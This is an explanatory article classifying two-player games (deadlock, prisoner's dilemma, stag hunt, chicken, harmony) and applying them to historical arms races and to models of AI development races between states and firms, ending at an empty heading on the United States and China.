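# The deadlock game and how to classify AI races by their payoffs

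## What deadlock is and how it differs from the prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and chicken

Deadlock is a two-player game in which each side would rather that both refuse to cooperate than that both cooperate. In game theory, a game is any situation in which the result of each player's choice depends on what the others choose. Scholars of international relations compare deadlock with three better-known games, the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken, to explain why governments have negotiated their way out of some arms races and not others. People now use the same names when they argue about whether the states and companies racing to build advanced artificial intelligence could agree to slow down.

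Rivals in deadlock have no reason to agree to stop racing, whereas both sides in a prisoner's dilemma would gain from such an agreement if they could rely on it. Rivals race just as hard in either game, and the two races can look identical from outside, so the classification starts from the players' preferences, not their conduct.

### Choices, outcomes and equilibria

The simplest games have two players, who each choose to *cooperate* (C) or *defect* (D). For rival states, cooperating means holding back and defecting means building weapons. In an AI race, cooperating usually means pausing or developing carefully, and defecting means racing. The four possible outcomes, with a player's own choice written first, are CC (both cooperate), DD (both defect), DC (the player defects alone) and CD (the player cooperates alone). A player's payoff structure is the order in which it ranks these outcomes.

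A choice is *dominant* if the player does better with it whatever the other side does. An *equilibrium*, or Nash equilibrium, is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* explains that such a pair is stable because each side is already making its best reply to the other. An equilibrium can still be an outcome that neither player likes.

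In the tables below, player A chooses the row and player B the column. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, from 3 for the best outcome down to 0 for the worst. The numbers only rank the outcomes, so a 2 is not necessarily twice as good as a 1. Bold type marks the equilibria, which are the cells where A would not gain by switching rows and B would not gain by switching columns.

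### The five games

| Deadlock | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | **2, 2** |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 2 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore dominant for A, and by the same reasoning for B. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and no other outcome is better for both players. Stanford's *Other Dilemmas*, a short guide to such games, uses the same payoffs and gives the example of two countries that do not want to disarm and so fail to reach an arms control agreement.

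The defining feature of deadlock is that both players prefer mutual defection (DD) to mutual cooperation (CC). The standard ranking is DC > DD > CC > CD, so mutual defection is each player's second choice, though short definitions often suggest it is the first. Each player's first choice is to defect while the other cooperates (DC), so a government in deadlock may sincerely urge its rival to disarm.

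| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | **1, 1** |

The prisoner's dilemma swaps the two middle outcomes of deadlock, so each player's ranking is DC > CC > DD > CD. In the story behind the name, a prosecutor holds two accomplices and invites each to inform on the other. In Norton's version, each prisoner serves one year if both stay silent and five if both inform; if only one informs, he goes free and the other serves ten. Informing is the dominant strategy, as defecting is in deadlock, and mutual defection is again the only equilibrium. Unlike in deadlock, both players would prefer mutual cooperation to this outcome. They cannot reach it through good will alone, because a player who trusts the other to cooperate still does better by defecting.

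| Stag hunt | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | **3, 3** | 0, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, 0 | **1, 1** |

The stag hunt comes from Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can leave to catch a rabbit, and the one who stays then goes hungry. The ranking is CC > DC > DD > CD. Each hunter wants to do whatever the other does, so neither choice is dominant and the game has two equilibria. Neither hunter is tempted to cheat a reliable partner, so the obstacle to cooperation is doubt about the other player.

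How much doubt the hunters can tolerate depends on the size of their payoffs as well as the order of their preferences. The political scientist Kenneth Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, held that only the order matters in a game played once. That is true of deadlock and the prisoner's dilemma, where a dominant choice is dominant however small its advantage, but it is too strong for the stag hunt. Suppose the payoffs measure how much each outcome is worth, not only how it ranks, and a hunter thinks the other will cooperate with probability *p*. Staying with the stag is then worth 3*p* on average and chasing the rabbit 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so the stag is the better choice only if *p* is above one half. If the value of a shared stag rises from 3 to 11, the order stays the same, but the stag becomes the better choice whenever *p* is above one tenth.

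| Chicken | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | **1, 3** |
| **A defects** | **3, 1** | 0, 0 |

In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. Swerving is cooperation, and the ranking is DC > CC > CD > DD, since each driver wants to hold course if the other will swerve but would rather lose face than collide. Again neither choice is dominant. Each player wants to do the opposite of the other, so in both equilibria one swerves and the other holds course, and the contest is over who gives way. Analysts usually think of nuclear crises as games of chicken. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, considered chicken too unstable to be a realistic model of an arms race in which both sides go on defecting. This objection is strongest when the rivals feel the harm of mutual defection as they go. If the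 harm comes years later, both may keep defecting for a long time before either has to decide whether to give way.

| Harmony | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | **3, 3** | 2, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

The last game in the set is harmony, in which cooperating is dominant for both players and each gets its best outcome when both cooperate. Oye's example is trade between two governments of convinced free-traders. Each believes that open markets benefit its country whatever other countries do, so neither needs a treaty to keep its market open.

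### Telling the games apart

Three comparisons are enough to classify a player's ranking of the four outcomes. The first is whether the player prefers CC to DD, and so would gain if both sides stopped. The second is whether it prefers DC to CC, and so would be tempted to cheat on a partner who had stopped. The third is whether it prefers DD to CD, and so would rather defect than hold back alone.

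| Game | Is CC better than DD? | Is DC better than CC? | Is DD better than CD? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stag hunt | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chicken | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harmony | Yes | No | No |

The remaining three patterns of answers are the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken with the labels "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged. They require a player who sometimes prefers the other side to defect, which is an odd preference in a race. There are twenty-four ways to rank the four outcomes, but only six if a player always prefers its rival to cooperate (CC over CD, and DC over DD). These six rankings make up the five games above, with harmony accounting for two because it can rank DC and CD either way round.

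Under this procedure, the 1940–41 crisis between the United States and Japan was a deadlock. Stein's *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990) reports how Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing ranked the outcomes in *Conflict Among Nations*, their 1977 study of international crises. Cooperating meant making concessions, and defecting meant standing firm. Each government most wanted the other to capitulate, then preferred war, then a compromise, and last of all its own capitulation. Compromise (CC) is therefore not better than war (DD), the other side's capitulation (DC) is better than compromise, and war is better than capitulating (CD). The answers are no, yes and yes for both governments.

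Stein concludes that because standing firm was each government's dominant strategy, reading the other's preferences correctly would not have changed what it did. Either government could still have misread the other and been surprised to find itself at war. He adds that President Roosevelt did not want war, since his first choice was for Japan to give in, but that he preferred war to a compromise. If both governments had ranked compromise above war, the game would have been a prisoner's dilemma. Both would still have stood firm and gone to war, but each would have preferred a settlement.

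Leaving CC out of an analysis can make a prisoner's dilemma look like deadlock, because the two games differ in how they rank CC and DD. Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. According to the memorandum, if only Britain built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable expense; if only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off; and if both built (DD), the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing. The writer therefore favoured building. As Jervis points out, he never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build (CC), though his remark about wasted money implies that Britain would have preferred this to two railways. Britain therefore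 was not in deadlock. Its preferences were those of a prisoner's dilemma if a one-sided advantage was worth the cost of the line, and of a stag hunt if it was not.

### Where the classification comes from and when cooperation is possible

In 1966, Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer sorted all the games with two players, two choices each and no ties in the rankings into 78 distinct kinds, most of them without names. Snyder and Diesing then applied games of this sort to diplomatic crises, and "deadlock" was among their terms. Stein puts the word in quotation marks when reporting their verdict on 1940–41, and Downs and colleagues trace the games' terminology to Snyder and Diesing and to Jervis. The name was therefore in use at least eight years before Oye's article, though it is less certain that Snyder and Diesing coined it.

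Jervis, writing a year after them, used the stag hunt and the repeated prisoner's dilemma to ask what makes two players more likely to arrive at CC. In both games CC is better for everyone than DD, so the players have a common interest and the difficulty lies in acting on it. Oye asked the prior question of when there is a common interest to act on. He defined cooperation as the conscious coordination of policies and set two conditions for it. The players must prefer CC to DD, or coordination would bring them no mutual benefit. They must also prefer DC to CD, or they would not need to coordinate, since each would do its part unasked. The prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken meet both conditions. Harmony fails the second, and deadlock fails the first. In deadlock, Oye wrote, the term "cooperation" is "devoid of meaning". For example, if the United States and the Soviet Union both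 preferred arms racing to arms control, there was no failure of cooperation to explain. Oye discussed these two neglected games partly in response to a warning from the political scientist Harrison Wagner that analysts were using the other three too readily.

His second condition is too loose. A player with the ranking CC > DC > CD > DD meets it by preferring DC to CD, yet cooperating is dominant for that player because CC beats DC and CD beats DD. Two such players will cooperate without any coordination. The comparisons in the table above correctly classify their game as harmony because each one holds the other player's choice fixed.

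Oye pointed out that, under his condition on mutual benefit, one unwilling player is enough for deadlock. If one side prefers DD to CC, no agreement to cooperate can benefit both, however much the other side wants one. But his conclusion that "conflict is inevitable" goes too far for these lopsided cases. Suppose that A has deadlock preferences and will always defect. If B has prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt preferences, its best reply is to defect as well, and the race goes on. If B has chicken preferences, it would rather give way than face mutual defection, so A gets its first choice without a contest. The outcome is similar in Oye's own example of a lopsided case, in which a free-trading government faces one that believes in self-sufficiency. The free-trader keeps its market open, the other keeps its market closed, and neither can offer anything that would change the other's mind about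 trade.

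## Working out the game from the stakes of an AI race

Few people have a settled ranking of the four outcomes of an AI race, but many have views about its stakes: how much winning is worth, how bad losing would be, and how likely the AI is to escape control. A model combines these views into a payoff for each outcome, and the three comparisons (CC with DD, DC with CC, DD with CD) then identify the game. Two models can produce different games from the same stakes, mainly because they use different assumptions about what each side gets if both hold back.

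### From stakes to payoffs

The simplest model comes from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (August 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong by the philosophy lecturer Vaughn Papenhausen. In it, two sides each choose whether to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. The first superintelligence determines the outcome for both sides, because it can block or defeat any later one. A side that races alone is sure to be first, and if both race, each has an even chance.

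Let *W* be the winner's gain, *L* the loser's payoff when the winner keeps control of its AI, *K* the loss to each side in a catastrophe, and *q* the probability that the winner loses control and causes one. If both sides pause, each gets 0. An even race with no risk of catastrophe would be worth *M* = (*W* + *L*)/2 to each side.

| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| CC (both pause) | 0 |
| DC (only I race) | (1 − *q*)*W* − *qK* |
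| DD (both race) | (1 − *q*)*M* − *qK* |
| CD (only I pause) | (1 − *q*)*L* − *qK* |

DD is always better than CD here. Once the other side is racing, the risk of catastrophe is *q* whatever I do, and racing too gives me a chance of winning. That rules out chicken, and it rules out harmony unless catastrophe is certain.

DC is better than CC if (1 − *q*)*W* > *qK*, or equivalently *q* < *W*/(*W* + *K*). Above that threshold, neither side wants to race alone, and the game is a stag hunt. DD is better than CC if (1 − *q*)*M* > *qK*, or equivalently *q* < *M*/(*M* + *K*). The game is then deadlock, which is possible only if *M* is positive. Between the two thresholds, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

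If winning is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −9, the game becomes a stag hunt when the chance of catastrophe reaches 10%. If a catastrophe is worth −99, that happens at 1%. Papenhausen was replying to the writer Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence cannot restrain an AI race unless the chance of doom is well above 50%. In this model, the threshold reaches 50% only if a catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. One commenter on the post thought winning might be that good, since the winner could gain the use of resources far beyond the Earth.

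### How bad it is to lose

Papenhausen assumed that the loser loses exactly what the winner gains, so that *L* = −*W* and *M* = 0. An even race is then a coin toss for a fixed prize, and any risk of catastrophe makes it worse than a mutual pause. Deadlock cannot occur. A footnote mentions that it can if losing is less bad than winning is good, but adds that "nothing much interesting happens". That is fair if the only question is where the stag hunt begins, because *L* does not affect that threshold. It is not fair if the question is whether the two sides have anything to agree on, as the figures for *W* = 1 and *K* = 9 show:

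| Loser's payoff *L* | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Never | *q* below 10% | *q* above 10% |
| −0.5 | *q* below 2.7% | 2.7% to 10% | *q* above 10% |
| +0.5 | *q* below 7.7% | 7.7% to 10% | *q* above 10% |

In the middle row, the payoffs at a 1% chance of catastrophe are 0.90 for DC, 0.16 for DD, 0 for CC and −0.59 for CD, which is the deadlock ranking. At 5%, DD falls to −0.21 while DC is still worth 0.50, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, racing alone is worth −1, so neither side wants to race if the other has paused.

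The prisoner's dilemma shrinks as losing gets less bad because only one of its two boundaries moves. A side that races alone never loses the race, and a mutual pause has no loser, so *L* doesn't affect the comparison of DC with CC. When both race, each side loses half the time, so a better *L* makes DD more attractive and raises the threshold below which deadlock holds. If losing is nearly as good as winning, a side that is tempted to race alone will find a mutual race almost as attractive.

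In the bottom row, a side that puts the risk below 5.3% would rather its rival build superintelligence alone than have nobody build it. Its ranking becomes DC > DD > CD > CC, with the mutual pause last. The three answers are still those of deadlock, but the case against a pause is stronger than in the standard version. Commenters on the post gave reasons someone might hold this view. A victorious rival would probably not wipe out the losers and might share many of their values, and a person who expects to die of old age might see rapid progress as the only way to avoid it.

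Unequal odds can also produce deadlock. Suppose that *L* is −1, as Papenhausen assumed, but one side has a 75% chance of winning if both race. Before accounting for the risk of catastrophe, the race is worth 0.5 to that side, compared with 0 when the odds were even. It therefore prefers mutual racing to a mutual pause whenever *q* is below 5.3%, while its rival always prefers the pause. A clear lead can therefore remove the common interest in pausing that the two sides had when they were level.

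The absence of chicken depends on assuming that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. Suppose instead that each racer's AI separately carries an 8% risk, which makes the total risk 15.4% if both race. If *L* is 0, the payoffs are 0.20 for DC, 0 for CC, −0.72 for CD and −0.96 for DD. This game is chicken, whereas the original assumption would have given a prisoner's dilemma. At risks above 10% per racer, the same change turns the stag hunt into harmony, a possibility that Papenhausen acknowledged in reply to a comment.

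### What a mutual pause is worth

Setting the payoff of a pause at 0 assumes that pausing means giving up the AI altogether. Other modellers assume that the only effect of restraint is to make the AI safer, which can rule out deadlock before anyone estimates the risks.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modelled two countries that each choose between a baseline and an accelerated pace. In their model, exactly one country develops artificial general intelligence, an AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. That country receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance is *x*, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both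 countries' payoffs fall by *c* because of the added risk of disaster.

Accelerating alone is better than mutual restraint if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*. The left side is the value of the improved chance of coming first. If it exceeds the cost, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Otherwise it is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the payoff ranking of a stag hunt. For example, let *A* be 10, *B* be 2 and *x* be one quarter, so the left side equals 2. With *c* = 1, the payoffs are 7 for DC, 6 for CC, 5 for DD and 3 for CD, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With *c* = 3, they are 5 for DC, 6 for CC, 3 for DD and 1 for CD, so it is a stag hunt.

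No values of *A*, *B* and *x* can make this game deadlock. Mutual restraint gives each country (*A* + *B*)/2, and mutual acceleration gives it (*A* + *B*)/2 − *c*. The prize and the chances of winning are the same in both cases, so mutual acceleration always leaves each country worse off by *c*. In an appendix, Abraham and colleagues consider a negative *c*, which would make mutual acceleration better for both, and dismiss it as implausible because it would mean that uncontrolled AI was beneficial. But *c* is the only term in the model through which speed can affect the countries' joint welfare. If both countries valued getting the AI's medical or economic benefits sooner more than they feared the extra risk, the net cost of speed would be negative even though both regarded uncontrolled AI as a disaster.

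*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interest, and its model has the same feature. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth between 0 and 1. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, which subtracts *K* from both sides' payoffs, while a state that pauses has no such risk. If both states pause, one of them still wins, with the same odds as if both had raced. Mutual racing therefore gives each state 85% of the value of a mutual pause, minus 0.15*K*. As long as *K* is positive, no state can prefer DD to CC.

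The effect is clearest when the same stakes are applied to two models. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, a catastrophe does 2 units of harm, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, suppose also that two states are equally capable and that technological uncertainty is at the lower of the two levels they plot. Racing against a paused rival then raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

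| | Papenhausen's model | Roussel and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|
| CC | 0 | 0.50 |
| DC | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| DD | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| CD | −0.30 | −0.06 |
| Game | Deadlock | Stag hunt |

Mutual racing is worth the same in both columns. The classifications differ because the players lose the prize by pausing in one model and keep it in the other. A real pause would probably fall between the two, since it might delay the AI by years and make it safer. If we replace the 0 in the left-hand column with a value *V*, the game is deadlock when *V* is below 0.125, a prisoner's dilemma between 0.125 and 0.55, and a stag hunt above 0.55. So two people who agree about every risk in the race can still disagree about which game it is, if one thinks a pause would only delay the AI and the other thinks it would cancel it.

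The two assumptions also have opposite implications for a policy of making defeat less painful. Such a policy helps a moratorium in the model of Roussel and colleagues, because it weakens the temptation to cheat and leaves the order of CC and DD unchanged. In Papenhausen's model, it leaves that temptation unchanged but makes open racing more attractive, which can turn a prisoner's dilemma into deadlock.

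An early classification of AI races shows how deadlock can arise when states that cooperate still get the benefits of AI but must share them. Ehrik Aldana's *A Theory of International AI Coordination* (The Yale Review of International Studies, June 2018) considered two states deciding whether to keep to a joint development regime. Members share the benefits of the AI that the regime builds. A defector also runs its own programme, which may benefit it and may harm both states. If both defect, each has only its own programme but faces the dangers of both.

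In Aldana's example of deadlock, beneficial AI is worth 13 and harmful AI costs 7. The regime has a 75% chance of producing the good kind and a 25% chance of the bad, against 70% and 30% for a state working alone, and members split the benefit equally. The payoffs follow:

- CC: half of 0.75 × 13, minus 0.25 × 7, which is 3.125
- DC: 3.125 + 0.7 × 13 − 0.3 × 7, which is 10.125
- DD: 0.7 × 13 − 2 × 0.3 × 7, which is 4.9
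- CD: 3.125 − 0.3 × 7, which is 1.025

The order is 10.125 > 4.9 > 3.125 > 1.025, so the game is correctly labeled a deadlock, although the essay's table misprints one player's payoff for CC as 1.25. The states prefer racing, even though it is riskier in every respect, because two racers can each win the full 13, while two partners must divide a single 13. If the regime let both states use its AI in full, CC would be worth 8 to each and the game would no longer be a deadlock.

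### Labels that do not fit the numbers

Aldana's examples of the prisoner's dilemma and chicken are also correct, but the example of a stag hunt is not. It gives these payoffs, with the equilibrium in bold:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | **0.19, 2.71** | −4.91, 2.51 |
| **A defects** | −4.81, −7.49 | −10.1, −10.4 |

If B cooperates, A gets 0.19 by cooperating and −4.81 by defecting. If B defects, A gets −4.91 by cooperating and −10.1 by defecting. Cooperating is therefore dominant for A. It is also dominant for B, who gets more by cooperating than by defecting in both cases (2.71 against 2.51, and −7.49 against −10.4). Both prefer CC to DD, so the game is harmony, and neither state needs assurance that the other will cooperate. The essay's description of the stag hunt contains the same mistake, because it presents cooperation as the dominant strategy for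 both players, and cooperation is never dominant in a stag hunt.

Changing the numbers would not easily fix the example. In Aldana's formulas, unlike in a stag hunt, a state whose partner defects still collects its full share from the regime. It also faces extra risk from the defector's programme, but it would face that risk even if it defected too. Leaving the regime could therefore be the best reply to a defector but a bad reply to a cooperator only if membership had a negative value to begin with.

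Abraham and colleagues make a smaller error of this kind in their model's conditions for chicken. They require that the slower country be more likely to come first, and that either the second mover get more than the first or *c* be negative. Neither case is chicken, because DD becomes better than CD when the second mover gets more, and better than CC when *c* is negative.

A classification can also group games correctly and still hide the difference that matters for an agreement. Roussel and colleagues sort races into four "worlds" according to which outcomes are stable:

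- **Safe Harmony:** both states pause, whatever the other does.
- **Trust:** mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, and both states prefer the pause.
- **Preemption:** mutual racing is the only stable outcome.
- **Subversion:** the leading state pauses and the lagging one races.

For equally capable states, with the same low uncertainty as before and nothing for the loser, Preemption holds if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Trust holds from there to about 8.9 times, and Safe Harmony above that. The appendix has errors in some intermediate algebra, but its thresholds are correct. Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races, requires a wide gap in capability. If the leader would win 88% of the time at equal pace, Subversion holds when a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. The leader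 expects to win anyway, so it has little to gain from taking risks, while the laggard has no other way to catch up.

The loss of information occurs in Preemption. A method based only on equilibria puts the prisoner's dilemma and deadlock in one class, because finding the equilibria never requires comparing CC with DD. The omission does no harm in this model, since the payoffs exclude deadlock, but anyone who applied the four worlds to actual states would have to make that comparison separately.

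Roussel and colleagues note that Preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma but is broader. Their formulas show that it also covers games in which the two sides have different preferences. For example, if the leader would win 73% of the time at equal pace and a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good, the laggard has the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma and the leader those of a stag hunt. The leader would rather pause if it could rely on the laggard to do the same, but the laggard prefers to race whatever the leader does, so the leader races too.

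### Races that take time

All the calculations so far treat the race as a single choice. When a race lasts for years, the rivals also earn payoffs along the way, and these can create deadlock even in the RAND model.

In the repeated version of Abraham and colleagues' game, the countries invest round after round. In each round there is a probability *p* that general intelligence does not arrive, in which case the countries collect an interim return, such as income from lesser AI systems. This return is *r* for each country if both hold back and *s* if both accelerate. On average they collect it *p*/(1 − *p*) times before the race ends, but they bear the cost *c* only once. If neither country changes pace during the race, mutual acceleration is better than mutual restraint when *p*(*s* − *r*) > (1 − *p*)*c*.

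With *p* = 0.9 there are nine such rounds on average. If *c* is 3, DD exceeds CC once acceleration earns each country a little over one third more per round. The game is then a deadlock, provided that a country accelerating alone earns at least as much in the meantime as it would if both accelerated, and that a country holding back while the other accelerates earns no more than it would by accelerating too.

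Abraham and colleagues emphasise the opposite case, showing that if *r* is greater than *s* and the race is likely to be long, two countries can sustain restraint by threatening to accelerate permanently after any breach. If *s* is sufficiently greater than *r*, the threat deters neither country, because both prefer that outcome. The model makes this kind of deadlock too easy to reach, since *p* is the same at either pace. If acceleration brought the end of the race nearer, the countries would have fewer rounds in which to collect the higher return.

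*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed as they watch each other. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' maximum speed, and disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Because α is greater than β, both firms' profits grow when they advance side by side. The alternative to racing is "pacing", in which both firms advance in step with safety research.

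Suppose the hazard rate is a constant λ whenever capability is ahead of safety. Then both firms are better off racing forever than pacing when λ < (1 − *g*)(α − β). The left side is the risk that racing adds, and the right side is the profit growth that both firms give up by slowing down. This region is deadlock, though Fudenberg and Koh do not use the word. They prove that firms whose capability starts level with safety will not pace permanently in it. The region exists only because α exceeds β, just as deadlock in Papenhausen's model needs a positive *M*. The model counts only the firms' own lost profits from a disaster, so the region would be smaller if they cared about the harm to other people.

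Above that threshold, the result differs from the one-shot games. As long as λ is no higher than (1 − *g*)α, two level firms can sustain permanent pacing if and only if both prefer it to permanent racing. Each firm sees at once when the other speeds up and responds by racing, so neither can keep the gains of racing alone. Whether restraint is possible therefore depends on the comparison of CC with DD, and no longer on the comparison of DC with CC, which separates the prisoner's dilemma from the stag hunt. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, for instance, pacing becomes possible once the hazard rate reaches 0.5.

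Firms are again tempted to race alone if they can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see each other's models only after a delay. For hazard rates between the two thresholds, pacing can survive only up to a maximum delay. If the delay is longer, a firm can build a lasting lead before its rival finds out, and both race although both would rather pace. At hazard rates of (1 − *g*)α and above, pacing survives any delay, because a firm would rather stay level with safety even if its rival did not.

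## Finding out which game the rivals are in

Rivals race in both deadlock and the prisoner's dilemma, so an observer cannot tell from the race which of the two they are playing. Suppose the observer starts out thinking that deadlock, a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt are equally likely, and that rivals in a stag hunt race half the time. Once a race begins, the observer should lower the probability of a stag hunt from 33% to 20% and raise the other two to 40% each, which leaves deadlock and the prisoner's dilemma equally likely.

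Scholars have often assumed which game rivals are in. Many used the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt to argue that much international conflict comes from the lack of any authority above governments rather than from aggressive aims. Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, replied that these two games are usually inadequate models of international cooperation. Oye turned the warning into a rule that analysts who observe a conflict should suspect deadlock first, and ask why the rivals missed a common interest only after finding that they had one. The rule is sound about where the burden of proof lies, but it gives no reason to think that deadlock is the more likely game.

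### The guaranteed-pause test

Evidence is useful only if it helps show how each side ranks CC and DD. If both sides were offered a pause with a perfect guarantee that neither could cheat, DC and CD would be impossible, and each side would have to choose between pausing together (CC) and racing together (DD). A side with the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma would accept the pause, and a side in deadlock would refuse it.

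Players in a stag hunt, chicken or harmony would also accept, so acceptance rules out deadlock but doesn't identify the game. Distinguishing the prisoner's dilemma from the stag hunt still requires comparing DC with CC.

Nobody can give states a perfect guarantee, and a government may refuse a real offer for reasons unrelated to deadlock. It may want the pause but not the inspections. In a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are so entangled that checking compliance would require intrusive monitoring of military and economic secrets. A government may also dislike being frozen in second place, or fear a third country that the agreement does not cover. One that would accept a six-month pause might refuse a ten-year one. The test result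 therefore applies only to a particular pause, compared with a particular forecast of the race it would replace.

### What counts as evidence

Real diplomacy comes closest to the test when a government publishes its terms and a rival accepts them. The government should then sign if it wanted the deal, but has to find new objections if it is in deadlock. However, a government that wanted the deal may also hesitate, because it suspects a trick or because circumstances have changed since it made the offer.

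Demands made during talks are harder to interpret. A government with deadlock payoffs can demand conditions it expects the other side to reject, then take credit for having tried. Strict inspection is an obvious choice, but a sincere government that feared being cheated would demand it too. A government that badly wants a pause may also feign indifference to get better terms.

States can say they want a pause without meaning it, so scholars look for signals that require a sacrifice. In a Boston College dissertation on how policymakers judge an adversary's reassurances, Andrew Bowen summarises the theory that only a sincere state would attach a sacrifice to its signal and accept it. A unilateral halt would be such a signal. But holding back alone is the worst outcome in a prisoner's dilemma as well as in deadlock, so a state that would gladly join a guaranteed pause may still refuse to go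 first. Its refusal is therefore weak evidence of deadlock, even though a unilateral halt would be good evidence of sincerity.

Internal records are better evidence than any of these, because they record what officials told one another. But they usually come out decades late, and they often show that a government had no single ranking of the outcomes, because one department favoured an agreement and another opposed it.

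### The disarmament talks of 1955

The fullest attempt to answer this question from records concerns the United Nations disarmament talks of the mid-1950s. In September 1954 the Soviet Union dropped its demand for an unconditional ban on nuclear weapons and agreed to negotiate on an Anglo-French plan, which would phase in the ban alongside cuts to conventional forces. On 10 May 1955 it accepted the troop ceilings that the Western powers had proposed, including 1 to 1.5 million for itself and for the United States, and offered to admit inspectors at ports, railway junctions and airfields. According to *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* (Evangelista, 1990), the two sides were by then close to agreeing on the main terms of a treaty.

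No treaty followed. At the Geneva summit in July, President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", a plan for each side to photograph the other's territory from the air. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) lists it among the failed attempts at nuclear cooperation. In September the American delegate, Harold Stassen, placed a reservation on all US positions from before Geneva, including the ceilings Moscow had just accepted.

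Evangelista concluded from American files that the United States did not favour an agreement at the time, so the game was deadlock, though from outside it could pass for a prisoner's dilemma in which mistrust defeated a common interest. His sources included papers on a disarmament policy progress report that Stassen sent Eisenhower on 26 May. The Joint Chiefs of Staff commented on the report on 16 June and Defense Secretary Charles Wilson on 28 June, and the National Security Council discussed it on 30 June. Evangelista blamed domestic pressure to arm. He argued that scholars overlook this pressure when they treat each state as a single player or explain such failures by the mental habits of individual leaders.

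Evangelista's verdict is persuasive but not conclusive. American reluctance amounts to deadlock only if officials would have preferred the arms race even if they had been sure the Soviets would comply. The Soviets conceded in their proposal that a country could make nuclear weapons without inspectors finding out, and an official worried about hidden bombs would have rejected the treaty in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt too. But that worry does not easily explain why Washington also backed away from its own troop ceilings.

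The case also shows that such evidence can take decades to become public. Officials in the Reagan administration refused in 1982 to declassify much of Wilson's memorandum, and the government released it in full only in July 1989, at Evangelista's request, thirty-four years after Wilson wrote it. Public statements from the period would have been a poor substitute. Evangelista notes that Soviet advocates of arms control often had to assure critics at home that their country was strong enough to accept it. Some Western analysts believed these assurances, although the nuclear balance heavily favoured the United States at the time.

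### Rivals who misread each other

A race can also arise when neither side is in deadlock or tempted to cheat. For *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1985), the psychologist Scott Plous surveyed US senators and a group of surrogates for Soviet leaders, and reviewed political declarations from both countries. He proposed that the nuclear arms race was a "perceptual dilemma," in which each side most wanted mutual disarmament but believed the other most wanted to arm alone.

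Both players have stag hunt preferences, but each thinks the other has prisoner's dilemma preferences. With the stag hunt payoffs given earlier, a player will cooperate only if the other is more than 50% likely to cooperate, so a player who is 80% sure that the other always defects will arm. The other player reasons the same way, and each then takes the other's weapons as proof that its suspicion was correct.

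Both sides would pass the guaranteed-pause test, but if each is convinced that the other would fail it, neither may bother to make the offer. Plous's evidence for this is weaker than Evangelista's evidence for deadlock, because a senator has little reason to tell a researcher that he prefers an arms race to disarmament, and the Soviet answers did not come from Soviet leaders. The two findings are compatible, since Evangelista's concerns a few months in 1955 and Plous's concerns attitudes in the 1980s.

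### The United States and China

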